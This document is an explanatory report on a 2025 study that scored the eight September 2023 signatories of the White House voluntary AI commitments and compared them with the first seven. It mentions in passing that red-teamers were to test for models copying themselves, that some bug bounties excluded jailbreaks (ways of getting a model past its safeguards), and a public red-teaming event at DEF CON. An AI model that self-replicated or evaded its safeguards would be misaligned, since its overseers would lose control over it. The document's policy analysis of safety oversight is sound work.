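# How the eight companies that signed the White House AI commitments in September 2023 scored in a 2025 compliance study

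## What the eight companies promised and how the study scored them

Eight companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave them an average score of 44.6%, compared with 69.0% for the seven companies that had signed two months earlier.

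The commitments are eight promises on AI safety, security and public trust that technology companies made to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in the first round, in July 2023. On 12 September the White House announced a second round with the eight companies above. Officials described the promises as a "bridge to government action" because the administration was still drafting an executive order on AI and wanted Congress to legislate. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to 16.

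The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. Axios reported at the time, in *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge*, that they were not legally binding. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the companies' conduct or report it to the public. A company could therefore sign, change little and still claim to have complied.

The commitments have no fixed end date. The signatories meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House named no one to decide when that had happened. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, but Wang and colleagues wrote in the October 2025 version of their paper that the commitments "were not undone". The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists both 2023 rounds as "adopted" in *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing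 Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

The companies have been less clear. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. IBM and Salesforce answered with general statements about AI policy, and FedScoop printed no reply from Adobe, Cohere, Palantir or Stability AI. This is weak evidence for December 2026, but it suggests that the commitments are formally still in place.

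### The commitments and their scope

The companies promised to:

1. carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a system in order to find its dangerous behaviour, with their own staff and with outside experts;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run it;
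4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. give AI-made audio and images provenance, meaning watermarks or metadata that show where they came from;
6. publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

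Some of the promises are quite concrete. For model weights, the companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats and store the weights in a secure environment. Commitment 7 is much looser, with companies "commit[ting] generally" to aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Commitment 6, which covers public reports, is the main promise to publish anything, although in commitment 1 the companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in those reports.

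Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 contain duties that apply only to models or systems "within scope", which the White House defined differently for the two rounds. The July document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The document the second-round companies signed, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model that is more powerful overall than the signing company's own "current most advanced model". Wang and colleagues quote both clauses accurately.

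The difference matters a lot for smaller developers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, noted that the July clause left out any system no more capable than GPT-4. Under that clause, Cohere or Salesforce could have kept releasing language models below GPT-4's level without taking on any model-specific duties. The September clause compares a company's new model with its own previous best, so a more capable model is covered however far it is behind the frontier.

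The White House also softened parts of the September text. It added that companies' responsibilities differ with their roles in developing AI, and that red-teaming and information sharing must respect privacy laws and contractual obligations. Red-teamers still have to give significant attention to a list of dangers, from help with biological weapons to models that copy themselves, but only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Wang and colleagues based their test for this part of commitment 1 on the July wording, which lacks that qualifier, so even the maker of an image generator must show that it tested for self-replication to earn the point.

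### The companies and their flagship systems

Many of the tests concern a particular system. For those, Wang and colleagues examined one flagship system per company as of 31 December 2024. They chose the model they judged most prominent or most capable, guided by the company's own descriptions. For companies that generally do not build models, they chose a product.

| Company | What it sells | Flagship system |
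|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Software for design, photography and documents | Firefly Image 3, an image generator |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | Command R+, a language model |
| IBM | Business software, cloud services and consulting | Granite 3.0, a family of language models |
| Nvidia | Chips for AI | Nemotron-4 340B, a language model |
| Palantir | Data-analysis software for governments and companies | Palantir AIP, a platform for using AI on a customer's own data |
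| Salesforce | Software for sales and customer service | xGen, a language model |
| Scale AI | Labelled training data and model testing | Donovan, a tool for military and intelligence planning |
| Stability AI | Image-generation models | Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator |

The choice follows from the September clause, which focuses on each company's most advanced model, but it doesn't always match the clause closely. AIP and Donovan are products, while the clause refers to generative models. For xGen, the scorers relied on a 2023 technical report about a version called XGen-7B. If that was already Salesforce's best model when the company signed, the model-specific promises did not strictly apply to it. The scorers also sometimes looked beyond the flagship model. They based Salesforce's points for describing appropriate and inappropriate uses on model cards (short public fact sheets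 about a model) for its Einstein products. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other models from the same companies may also fall within scope.

### The scoring procedure

Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford posted the study as a preprint on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. An abridged version appeared on 15 October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They modelled the method on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Bommasani, Klyman and others scored AI developers on how much they disclose.

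The commitments the White House wrote contain no criteria for when a company has done enough. To make them scorable, Wang and colleagues first divided the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into an indicator, a yes-or-no test worth one point.

| Commitment | Indicators | Subjects of the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | Internal red-teaming; external red-teaming; coverage of all the listed risks |
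| 2. Information sharing | 4 | Sharing with companies; sharing with government; membership of a forum; a forum that shares information on risks |
| 3. Model weights | 3 | Secure storage; detection of insider threats; access only for staff who need it |
| 4. Outside reporting | 2 | Bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems in an existing bug bounty |
| 5. Provenance | 4 | Marks on audio; marks on visual content; a detection tool; work on common standards |
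| 6. Public reporting | 7 | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; results of adversarial testing |
| 7. Societal risks | 4 | Trust and safety teams; AI safety research; privacy; protection of children |
| 8. Society's challenges | 3 | Research on major problems; education and training; public understanding of AI |

Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment has more weight in the total score if the White House included more separate items in it. Public reporting makes up almost a quarter of the score, while outside reporting of flaws makes up a fifteenth. Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no tests can lose information, but they preferred them because narrow questions leave scorers less room for subjective judgement.

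As evidence, Wang and colleagues accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. They first collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards, usage policies and similar documents by hand. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the text of each indicator. They checked every link it returned and used the tool only to supplement the manual search. Because the search period began in January 2023, a company could earn credit for something it had done before it signed. The search closed on 31 December 2024, a little over 15 months after the second-round companies signed.

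Two of the authors independently scored each of the 16 companies on each of the 30 indicators, for 480 pairs in total, and backed every score with a source and a quotation. A company received a 1 if they found enough public documentation to show that it satisfied the indicator, and a 0 if they found nothing relevant or judged what they found insufficient. In some cases where an indicator did not apply to a company, the company received the point by default.

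The two scorers agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, and all four authors discussed the rest until they settled on a score. They made the criteria more exact as disagreements came up, and some are demanding. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, for instance, a company must distinguish it from external red-teaming and show that it covers at least misuse, societal risks and national security. Wang and colleagues published a justification for every final score, so readers can trace each point to the document behind it.

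### One indicator as an example: AI systems in a bug bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws. In commitment 4, companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company can keep the promise by doing either but needs both for full marks.

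Adobe earns the point for the second half because the scorers found an Adobe document describing how it had extended its existing bug bounty to Firefly and to Content Credentials, its provenance labels. Crouse (2024), in *Adobe Adds Firefly and Content Credentials to Bug Bounty Program*, reported that members of Adobe's private programme could earn between $100 and $10,000 for finding flaws in either from 1 May 2024, and that the public programme would follow later that year. Adobe lists Firefly among the products its public programme covers. Adobe gets no point on the other indicator because it expanded an old bounty instead of starting a new one. It therefore receives half marks, although it has arguably met the commitment as the White House worded it.

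Salesforce also says it has met this commitment. In its progress report, it cites more than $18.9 million invested in a bug bounty programme that uses ethical hackers to prevent threats "across our technology offerings". Wang and colleagues gave it a 0 on both indicators because it never specifies that the programme covers its AI systems, though the quoted phrase could generously be read to include AI products.

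Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce a 0 on commitment 4, which is about third parties. The Salesforce article they cite for this score, *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes internal bug bounties on AI models, in which the company's own developers look for the flaws. Salesforce also points to a feedback feature through which users can report vulnerabilities, but it offers no reward. Salesforce may have been willing to pay an outside hacker for breaking one of its AI models in 2024, but Wang and colleagues found no document in which it said so publicly, and under their rules that is enough for a 0.

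## How the eight compare with the first seven companies

With their averages of 69.0% and 44.6%, the first-round companies passed about 21 of the 30 indicators each and the second-round companies about 13.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), Amazon and Meta (66.7% each) and Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi (36.7%). Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, of 15.6 percentage points for the first round and 6.4 for the second. Inflection's low score accounts for most of the difference in spread. The other six first-round companies average 74.4% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, close to that of the eight second-round companies.

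The two groups' scores barely overlap. IBM scored highest of the second-round companies with 53.3%, 13 points behind Amazon and Meta. Inflection is the only first-round company in the second round's range, and it ties with Adobe and Stability AI at the bottom. Apple, which signed alone in 2024, had the lowest score of all 16 companies, 13.3%.

In the August 2025 version of the study, Wang and colleagues gave the eight second-round companies an average of 42.5%. The revised scores add five points to the group's total. Palantir gained three for model-weight security, and Salesforce and Scale AI gained one each for sharing information with other companies. Scale AI's extra point is doubtful because the written justification still says that the company did not meet the indicator. Without that point, the revised average would be 44.2%, so it barely affects the comparison with the first seven companies.

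### Where the gap lies

Wang and colleagues don't compare the two rounds commitment by commitment, but adding up their scores for each indicator gives the following results.

| Commitment | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 57% (12 of 21 points) | 21% (5 of 24) |
| 2. Information sharing | 75% (21 of 28) | 38% (12 of 32) |
| 3. Model weights | 38% (8 of 21) | 13% (3 of 24) |
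| 4. Outside reporting | 71% (10 of 14) | 6% (1 of 16) |
| 5. Provenance | 100% (28 of 28) | 97% (31 of 32) |
| 6. Public reporting | 76% (37 of 49) | 61% (34 of 56) |
| 7. Societal risks | 71% (20 of 28) | 41% (13 of 32) |
| 8. Society's challenges | 43% (9 of 21) | 33% (8 of 24) |

Commitments 1, 2, 4 and 7 contain fewer than half of the indicators but account for about 70% of the gap in total scores.

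The gap between the two groups is widest, in percentage terms, on outside reporting, although this category has only two indicators. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, and the other four first-round companies earned one each. Of the eight second-round companies, Adobe earned one point and the rest earned none.

Some of this gap may come from how much the companies wrote about their programmes. Inflection received a point for a closed pilot bounty for invited security researchers. Cohere also had an invitation-only bounty, run with the security company Bugcrowd, but received a 0 because the scorers found too little information to judge what it did. The two programmes sound similar in the published justifications, and it isn't obvious why only one passed.

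**Information sharing.** Every company received the point for joining a forum that develops safety standards, because all 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a federal standards agency. The groups differ on the other three indicators:

- Six first-round companies and three second-round companies shared information with other companies.
- Six first-round companies, but only Stability AI in the second round, belonged to a forum or mechanism for sharing sensitive information about risks.
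- OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government. Both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

For both groups, Wang and colleagues required evidence of a lasting channel for non-public safety information to award the point on the government indicator. They gave no credit to Cohere and Stability AI for taking part in a Senate forum on AI, or to Palantir and Scale AI for selling to the government. Meta and Microsoft, two of the first seven companies, also got no point for providing services to the government.

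Four companies from each group earned the point for external red-teaming. The four in the second round (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) all earned it by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023 at which attendees tested language models. Most of the gap in red-teaming scores comes from internal red-teaming, where six of the first seven companies passed but only Nvidia did among the eight. OpenAI and Anthropic also earned the point for covering every risk on the White House's list, which none of the eight did.

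A company could do internal red-teaming and still score 0 for it. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but scored 0 because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Inflection failed for the same reason. Microsoft passed, although the published justification mentions only a team that looks for "safety and security vulnerabilities" in its models. The scorers may have been somewhat more generous to Microsoft, but one point makes little difference to the group average.

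**Societal risks.** Google and Inflection, both among the first seven, were the only companies to earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team. Five of the first seven (Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned the child protection point through partnerships with Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse material. The scorers found no relevant evidence for four of the eight (Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Scale AI).

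The eight companies in the second round scored 13% on securing model weights, all of it from default points given for indicators that did not apply. Palantir received all three of these points because the scorers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. None of the eight earned a point by describing its own security. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services to clients, but neither clearly disclosed using such measures for its own models. The first seven companies also scored low. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two of three possible points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and Meta and Inflection earned none.

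The remaining gaps are smaller, and some second-round companies match or beat the leaders. In public reporting, IBM and Nvidia earned six of the seven points, the same as Amazon and Google and one more than Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM and Nvidia missed the seventh point because they had no published safety evaluation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Microsoft failed that indicator for the same reason, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI passed it. On society's challenges, IBM and Salesforce earned two of the three points, as many as any first-round company, while Anthropic earned none.

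The near-tie on provenance is weak evidence about the companies' conduct. Default points, given to companies whose flagship systems don't generate audio or images, make up 24 of the second round's 31 points and 9 of the first round's 28. In the second round, only Adobe and Stability AI earned provenance points through their own work.

### Possible explanations

The first group had about two months longer to act on the commitments and publish evidence. Wang and colleagues say this may have helped but doubt that it explains the gap in scores, since both groups had more than 15 months before the search closed. They are probably right, because the study also counted actions taken before signing, and Inflection had as much time as OpenAI but scored less than half as high. Apple had only about five months, which may have hurt its score, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two 2023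 groups.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the first seven companies scored higher because their "business practices better align with the commitments", but they don't test this hypothesis. It is plausible, because the White House used nearly the same text for both rounds even though the second included companies that mainly sell software, chips or data services. The researchers point out that some commitments, such as securing model weights, made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

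The scores support this explanation only in part. Palantir and Scale AI, whose flagship systems are products built around AI models, have the lowest scores of the eight once default points are excluded, at about 30% and 31%. But Cohere and Stability AI, whose main business is building generative models, scored only 43.3% and 36.7%, and Inflection, which also builds them, scored 36.7%. Building models therefore does not guarantee a high score. The type of business also explains little of the gap in outside reporting, because a company can pay people to find flaws in an AI product whether or not it trained the underlying model.

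### Membership of the Frontier Model Forum

The scores divide more cleanly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most advanced AI systems, than by signing round. The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the ten other signatories. No second-round company belonged to the Forum. Inflection, the only first-round company outside it, scored eight points below the second-round average.

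Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and none of the later signatories are in it, so the effect of signing early can't be separated from the effect of membership. Inflection's low score suggests that signing early did not guarantee a high one, but one company is too little evidence that membership was what mattered.

Companies working on the most advanced models have more reason to join the Forum, and they are also more likely to have red teams and detailed safety reports. Membership may therefore mostly be a sign that a company's business fits the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the month they signed the commitments, but Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024. Joining can't explain anything those two had already done by then.

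The Forum might still have helped its members comply. Wang and colleagues note that it has published technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Those reports cover frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI, which are central to a different set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All seven first-round companies made the Seoul promises, but only Cohere and IBM did so from the second round. The scores therefore also can't separate any effect of the Seoul promises from that of signing date, although Inflection's result again suggests that making those promises didn't guarantee a high score.

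### How the scoring rules affect the gap

Wang and colleagues also gave each of the six Forum members two points based on membership alone, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. This isn't unreasonable, since commitment 2 asks companies to establish or join such a forum, but it means that members score higher partly because membership itself earns points.

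Other companies could earn the same points in different ways. IBM and Salesforce received the first point through the AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open and responsible AI. Stability AI received the second because it had committed to sharing information about child sexual abuse material.

The table below compares the published averages with two recalculations that are not in the study but use its scores. The first removes the two information-sharing indicators for every company. The second removes each indicator on which a company received a default point, from both that company's points and its maximum possible total.

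| Calculation | First round | Second round | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 69.0% | 44.6% | 24 |
| Without the two information-sharing indicators | 67.9% | 46.0% | 22 |
| Without default points | 67.0% | 37.5% | 30 |

The points that come directly from Forum membership therefore explain very little of the gap. Default points have a larger effect, but they narrow the gap. They make up about a quarter of the second round's points, compared with 6% of the first round's, so the published averages make the eight look closer to the first seven than their documented actions alone would. Without default points, Inflection's score also falls, to about 27%, below that of every second-round company.

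## What the scores can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company that scored 0 on an indicator may still have done what the indicator covers. They point out that only commitment 6 was a promise to publish, so a company could fulfill most of the others privately and get no credit.

The study gives two reasons for relying on public evidence. The companies made these promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency, so it seems fair to expect public proof. Each company also decides what to publish about itself, so it controls its own score. The first reason is a good one for holding companies to account. But a company's control over its score makes the score less useful for finding out what the company did, because a few well-written blog posts could raise it.

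Wang and colleagues concede that a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and that a company may have no right to disclose what it has told a government or another company. They reply that each of the three model-weight indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI described a service that controls access to its weights. Other companies could probably publish that much without making their weights easier to steal.

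A score of 0 is therefore weak evidence about how a company protects its model weights or whether it shares information with government. It is better evidence about bug bounties, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise. But a company can also run an invitation-only programme with little publicity, as Cohere did.

### What Palantir and Stability AI said when asked

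In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories asking what they had done to meet the White House commitments. The replies it collected (2025) include those of two of the eight companies, Palantir and Stability AI. The Center told both that it had found no materials from them about the commitments.

Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI a 0 for internal red-teaming because its model card didn't separate internal from external work. The company replied that it had set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024. This suggests that the scorers missed a real programme, but Stability AI might still have failed the indicator, because its reply mentioned "severe harms" without showing that the programme covered all the required areas.

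Palantir wrote that its bug bounty covered "the full range of Palantir's infrastructure and software". On a plain reading that includes its AI platform, but the scorers gave it a 0 because they found no mention of AI in the programme. For red-teaming, Palantir offered a paper on testing and evaluating workflows that use language models. The paper mentions red-teaming as one form of human review, but it is mostly general guidance and doesn't report a red-teaming exercise on Palantir's own platform.

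Both replies arrived in January 2025, after the study's search had closed, and both are the companies' own unverified accounts. They show that some zeros may be wrong, but two replies are too few to tell how many.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to check them, such as a report from each company, six months after signing, on what it did for each promise. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's voluntary commitments and matches them to its actions. Such disclosures would supply much of the missing evidence if they described specific actions. The scorers cited Salesforce's progress report for seven indicators but found enough detail to award points on only three.

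### Disagreement between the scorers

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 company-indicator pairs, or 75.6%. All four authors discussed the other 117, an average of about seven per company, while only five points separate the eight second-round companies.

Some of the agreement would have happened by luck. Suppose that each scorer had awarded points at random to 53.3% of the pairs, which is the share that received a point in the final scores. Both would have given a 1 in about 28% of cases and a 0 in about 22%, so they would have agreed about half the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

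(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.5 is an estimate, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often each scorer awarded a point. It assumes that both scorers awarded points at about the final rate, but it barely changes if both awarded them to 40% or 60% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues call the scorers' agreement "substantial", but a widely used scale for kappa counts 0.5 as "moderate".

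The final scores are probably more reliable than this, because they came after the discussions. But some judgements still look uneven. Cohere earned the point for reporting its model's limitations because its model card lists the languages the model supports. OpenAI described several safety challenges but failed the same indicator, because the scorers wanted a comprehensive account of the model's limitations.

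A few disputed scores could change the order of the eight companies. Nvidia and Salesforce are one point behind IBM, so either could move into first place. The gap between the two signing rounds is much more reliable. First-round companies scored more than seven points higher on average. For error alone to explain that, the scorers would have had to overrate first-round companies and underrate second-round companies by an average of almost four points each.

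Wang and colleagues also report some figures inconsistently. The text of the revised preprint gives Palantir's score as 36.7%, but the company's 14 points in the indicator table work out to 46.7%. The average for all 16 companies is 53% in the preprint's abstract, which is consistent with the table, but 54% in the conference version's abstract.

Wang and colleagues trace many of the scorers' disagreements to vague wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and what evidence is enough to show that a company has met it. Scorers would then have less to decide for themselves than in this study, where they had to work out, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

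### Weighting

Besides the published scores, Wang and colleagues calculated the average of each company's percentages on the eight commitments, which gives every commitment the same weight.

| Company | Indicators count equally | Commitments count equally |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 53% | 44% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 44% |
| Palantir | 47% | 44% |
| Cohere | 43% | 35% |
| Scale AI | 40% | 36% |
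| Adobe | 37% | 35% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 30% |

If each commitment counts equally, Palantir joins IBM and Salesforce at the top, and Stability AI is alone at the bottom. IBM and Nvidia lose some of their advantage because public reporting, where they did best, counts for an eighth of the total instead of almost a quarter.

Palantir's rise comes mostly from the points it received by default for model weights. Excluding that commitment from Palantir's score lowers its average to 36%, about level with Scale AI's.

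Neither weighting reflects how much each promise matters for safety. Someone worried about the theft of powerful models might give half the total to protecting model weights, while someone worried about deepfakes might do the same for provenance. The White House didn't rank the commitments, so there is no official weighting. Wang and colleagues released their scores and justifications partly so that others could try different schemes. The first round still scores higher after this change. Averaging the figures for each group gives about 66% for the first round and 39% for the second, a gap of 28 percentage points instead of 24.

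### Flagship systems and open weights

Scoring one flagship system per company kept the study manageable, but it left out other systems that the companies had promised to treat carefully. Nvidia, for example, received all four provenance points by default because its flagship is a language model, even though it also develops models that generate images and video. Wang and colleagues' criterion for marking visual content refers to "any of their publicly available AI models", so the study should have included those models.

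The scorers seem to have treated Stability AI differently from Nvidia. Stability AI's flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, makes only images, but they gave the company a 0 for marking audio. That is reasonable if they were considering Stable Audio, its music and sound generator, but then they should also have considered Nvidia's image models. Stability AI would have earned one more point if only flagships counted, and Nvidia could have lost several if other models counted too.

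A similar problem affects the scores for model weights. Palantir and Scale AI both have a product as their flagship, but only Palantir received the three default points. The same treatment would have raised Scale AI from 40% to 50%, level with Nvidia and Salesforce. The difference may be justified, because Scale AI had adapted a language model for military use and so had some weights of its own to protect. But Palantir told the Brennan Center that it had "limited exposure" to this issue, which suggests that it had some.

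By the end of 2024, five of the eight companies (Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI) had put the weights of their flagship models online for download. Some of their licences restricted commercial use, but anyone who obtained the files could run the models, so nobody needed to steal the weights.

Commitment 3 covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so companies with open flagship models still had to protect those models' weights during training and before deciding to release them, as well as the weights of any models they kept private. A thief who took the weights early could bypass any safety checks the company planned to finish before release. But a 0 is less worrying for a company with an open flagship than for one that keeps its best model's weights private. Adobe is the clearest example of a company with a private flagship and a 0, because it kept Firefly's weights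 private and the scorers found no relevant evidence of how it protected them.

Because the commitments fit some companies badly, Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring promises to individual companies or to roles, such as developing models or building products on them. As a precedent, they cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties to suit their platforms. Palantir similarly told the Brennan Center that most of the 2023 commitments were written for developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and that developing these was not its focus.

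### Evidence from before the signing

At least nine of the eight companies' 107 points depend on evidence from before they signed on 12 September 2023.

| Company | Indicator | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI | External red-teaming | Participation in a public red-teaming challenge | August 2023 |
| Nvidia | Internal red-teaming | Blog post about its AI red team | June 2023 |
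| Salesforce | Capabilities; limitations | XGen-7B technical report | Early September 2023 |
| Scale AI | Inappropriate uses | Acceptable use policy | 2022 |
| Salesforce | Protection of children | Announcement by Thorn, the child-safety organisation | 2019 |

The nine points include every point the eight companies earned for red-teaming. Four came from the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to a press release carried by Silicon UK (2023), the conference ran from 10 to 13 August, and the White House had announced the challenge in May. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post published two weeks before the eight signed, described the challenge as the first public event of its kind.

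The organisers' release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people attended the challenge and that they tested language models from companies including Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI. Scale AI earned its point without submitting a model of its own. It built the testing platform, as Nvidia also explained in *Strength in Numbers*.

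The points for the other three are also doubtful as evidence about their flagship systems. Command R+, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all came out in 2024, so nobody could have tested them at the challenge, and Stable Diffusion isn't a language model. The companies promised in commitment 1 to have outside red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", and one event in August 2023 can't show that they did this for models they released the following year.

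The remaining red-teaming point went to Nvidia for *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, which Pearce and Lucas (2023) published on 14 June. The team already existed three months before Nvidia signed the commitments.

The scores cannot show what the White House achieved, though people may read them that way. Signing in September cannot have caused something a company did in June, and even what a company did after signing may have had other causes. Adobe extended its bug bounty to Firefly in 2024, for example, but it might have done so anyway because customers wanted a secure product.

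To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would need to score the companies before and after September 2023 and compare them with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored each company once and included only companies that had signed. The six-month reports they recommend would help, especially if each company said what it had changed because of the commitments. But companies would still have an incentive to attribute work they had already planned to the commitments.

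Evidence from before the companies signed is less of a problem if the question is whether they keep their promises, because a company that already had a red team in June 2023 can keep its promise by continuing to use it. But a blog post from that time doesn't show that the company kept using the team.

Some of the evidence also comes from after the search period. IBM's point for describing inappropriate uses is based on a service description that Wang and colleagues list as accessed on 24 May 2025, almost five months after the search closed. IBM may have had the same restrictions in place in 2024, but a later web page can't establish that.

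### Outside checks

Melissa Heikkilä reviewed the commitments for MIT Technology Review in 2024, a year after the first signing. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of work on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. She contacted only the first seven companies to sign, so her review can't be used to confirm the scores of any of the eight companies that signed in September.

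The news site Transformer also looked at first-round companies that year, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In the article, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave all three a point for including AI systems in their bounties, so a 1 on that indicator can reflect quite a narrow programme.

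Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models, but Wang and colleagues said the programme included them and gave OpenAI both points for outside reporting. If Transformer was right, OpenAI's score is too high. Removing both points would lower the first-round average by about one percentage point, which wouldn't change the comparison with the eight. Wang and colleagues agreed with Transformer that Microsoft and Meta had not shown that they tested for self-replication.

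The best outside comparison for the eight companies' scores is probably IBM's result in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index, which fits its six points out of seven for public reporting in the compliance study. But Bommasani and Klyman worked on both projects. Also, the index measures how open a company is about building and distributing its models, which overlaps only partly with the White House commitments. It provides little evidence of whether IBM protects unreleased weights or pays outsiders to find flaws.

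As of December 2026, no other researchers appear to have rescored the eight companies on the commitments, and none of the eight appears to have published a response to the study.
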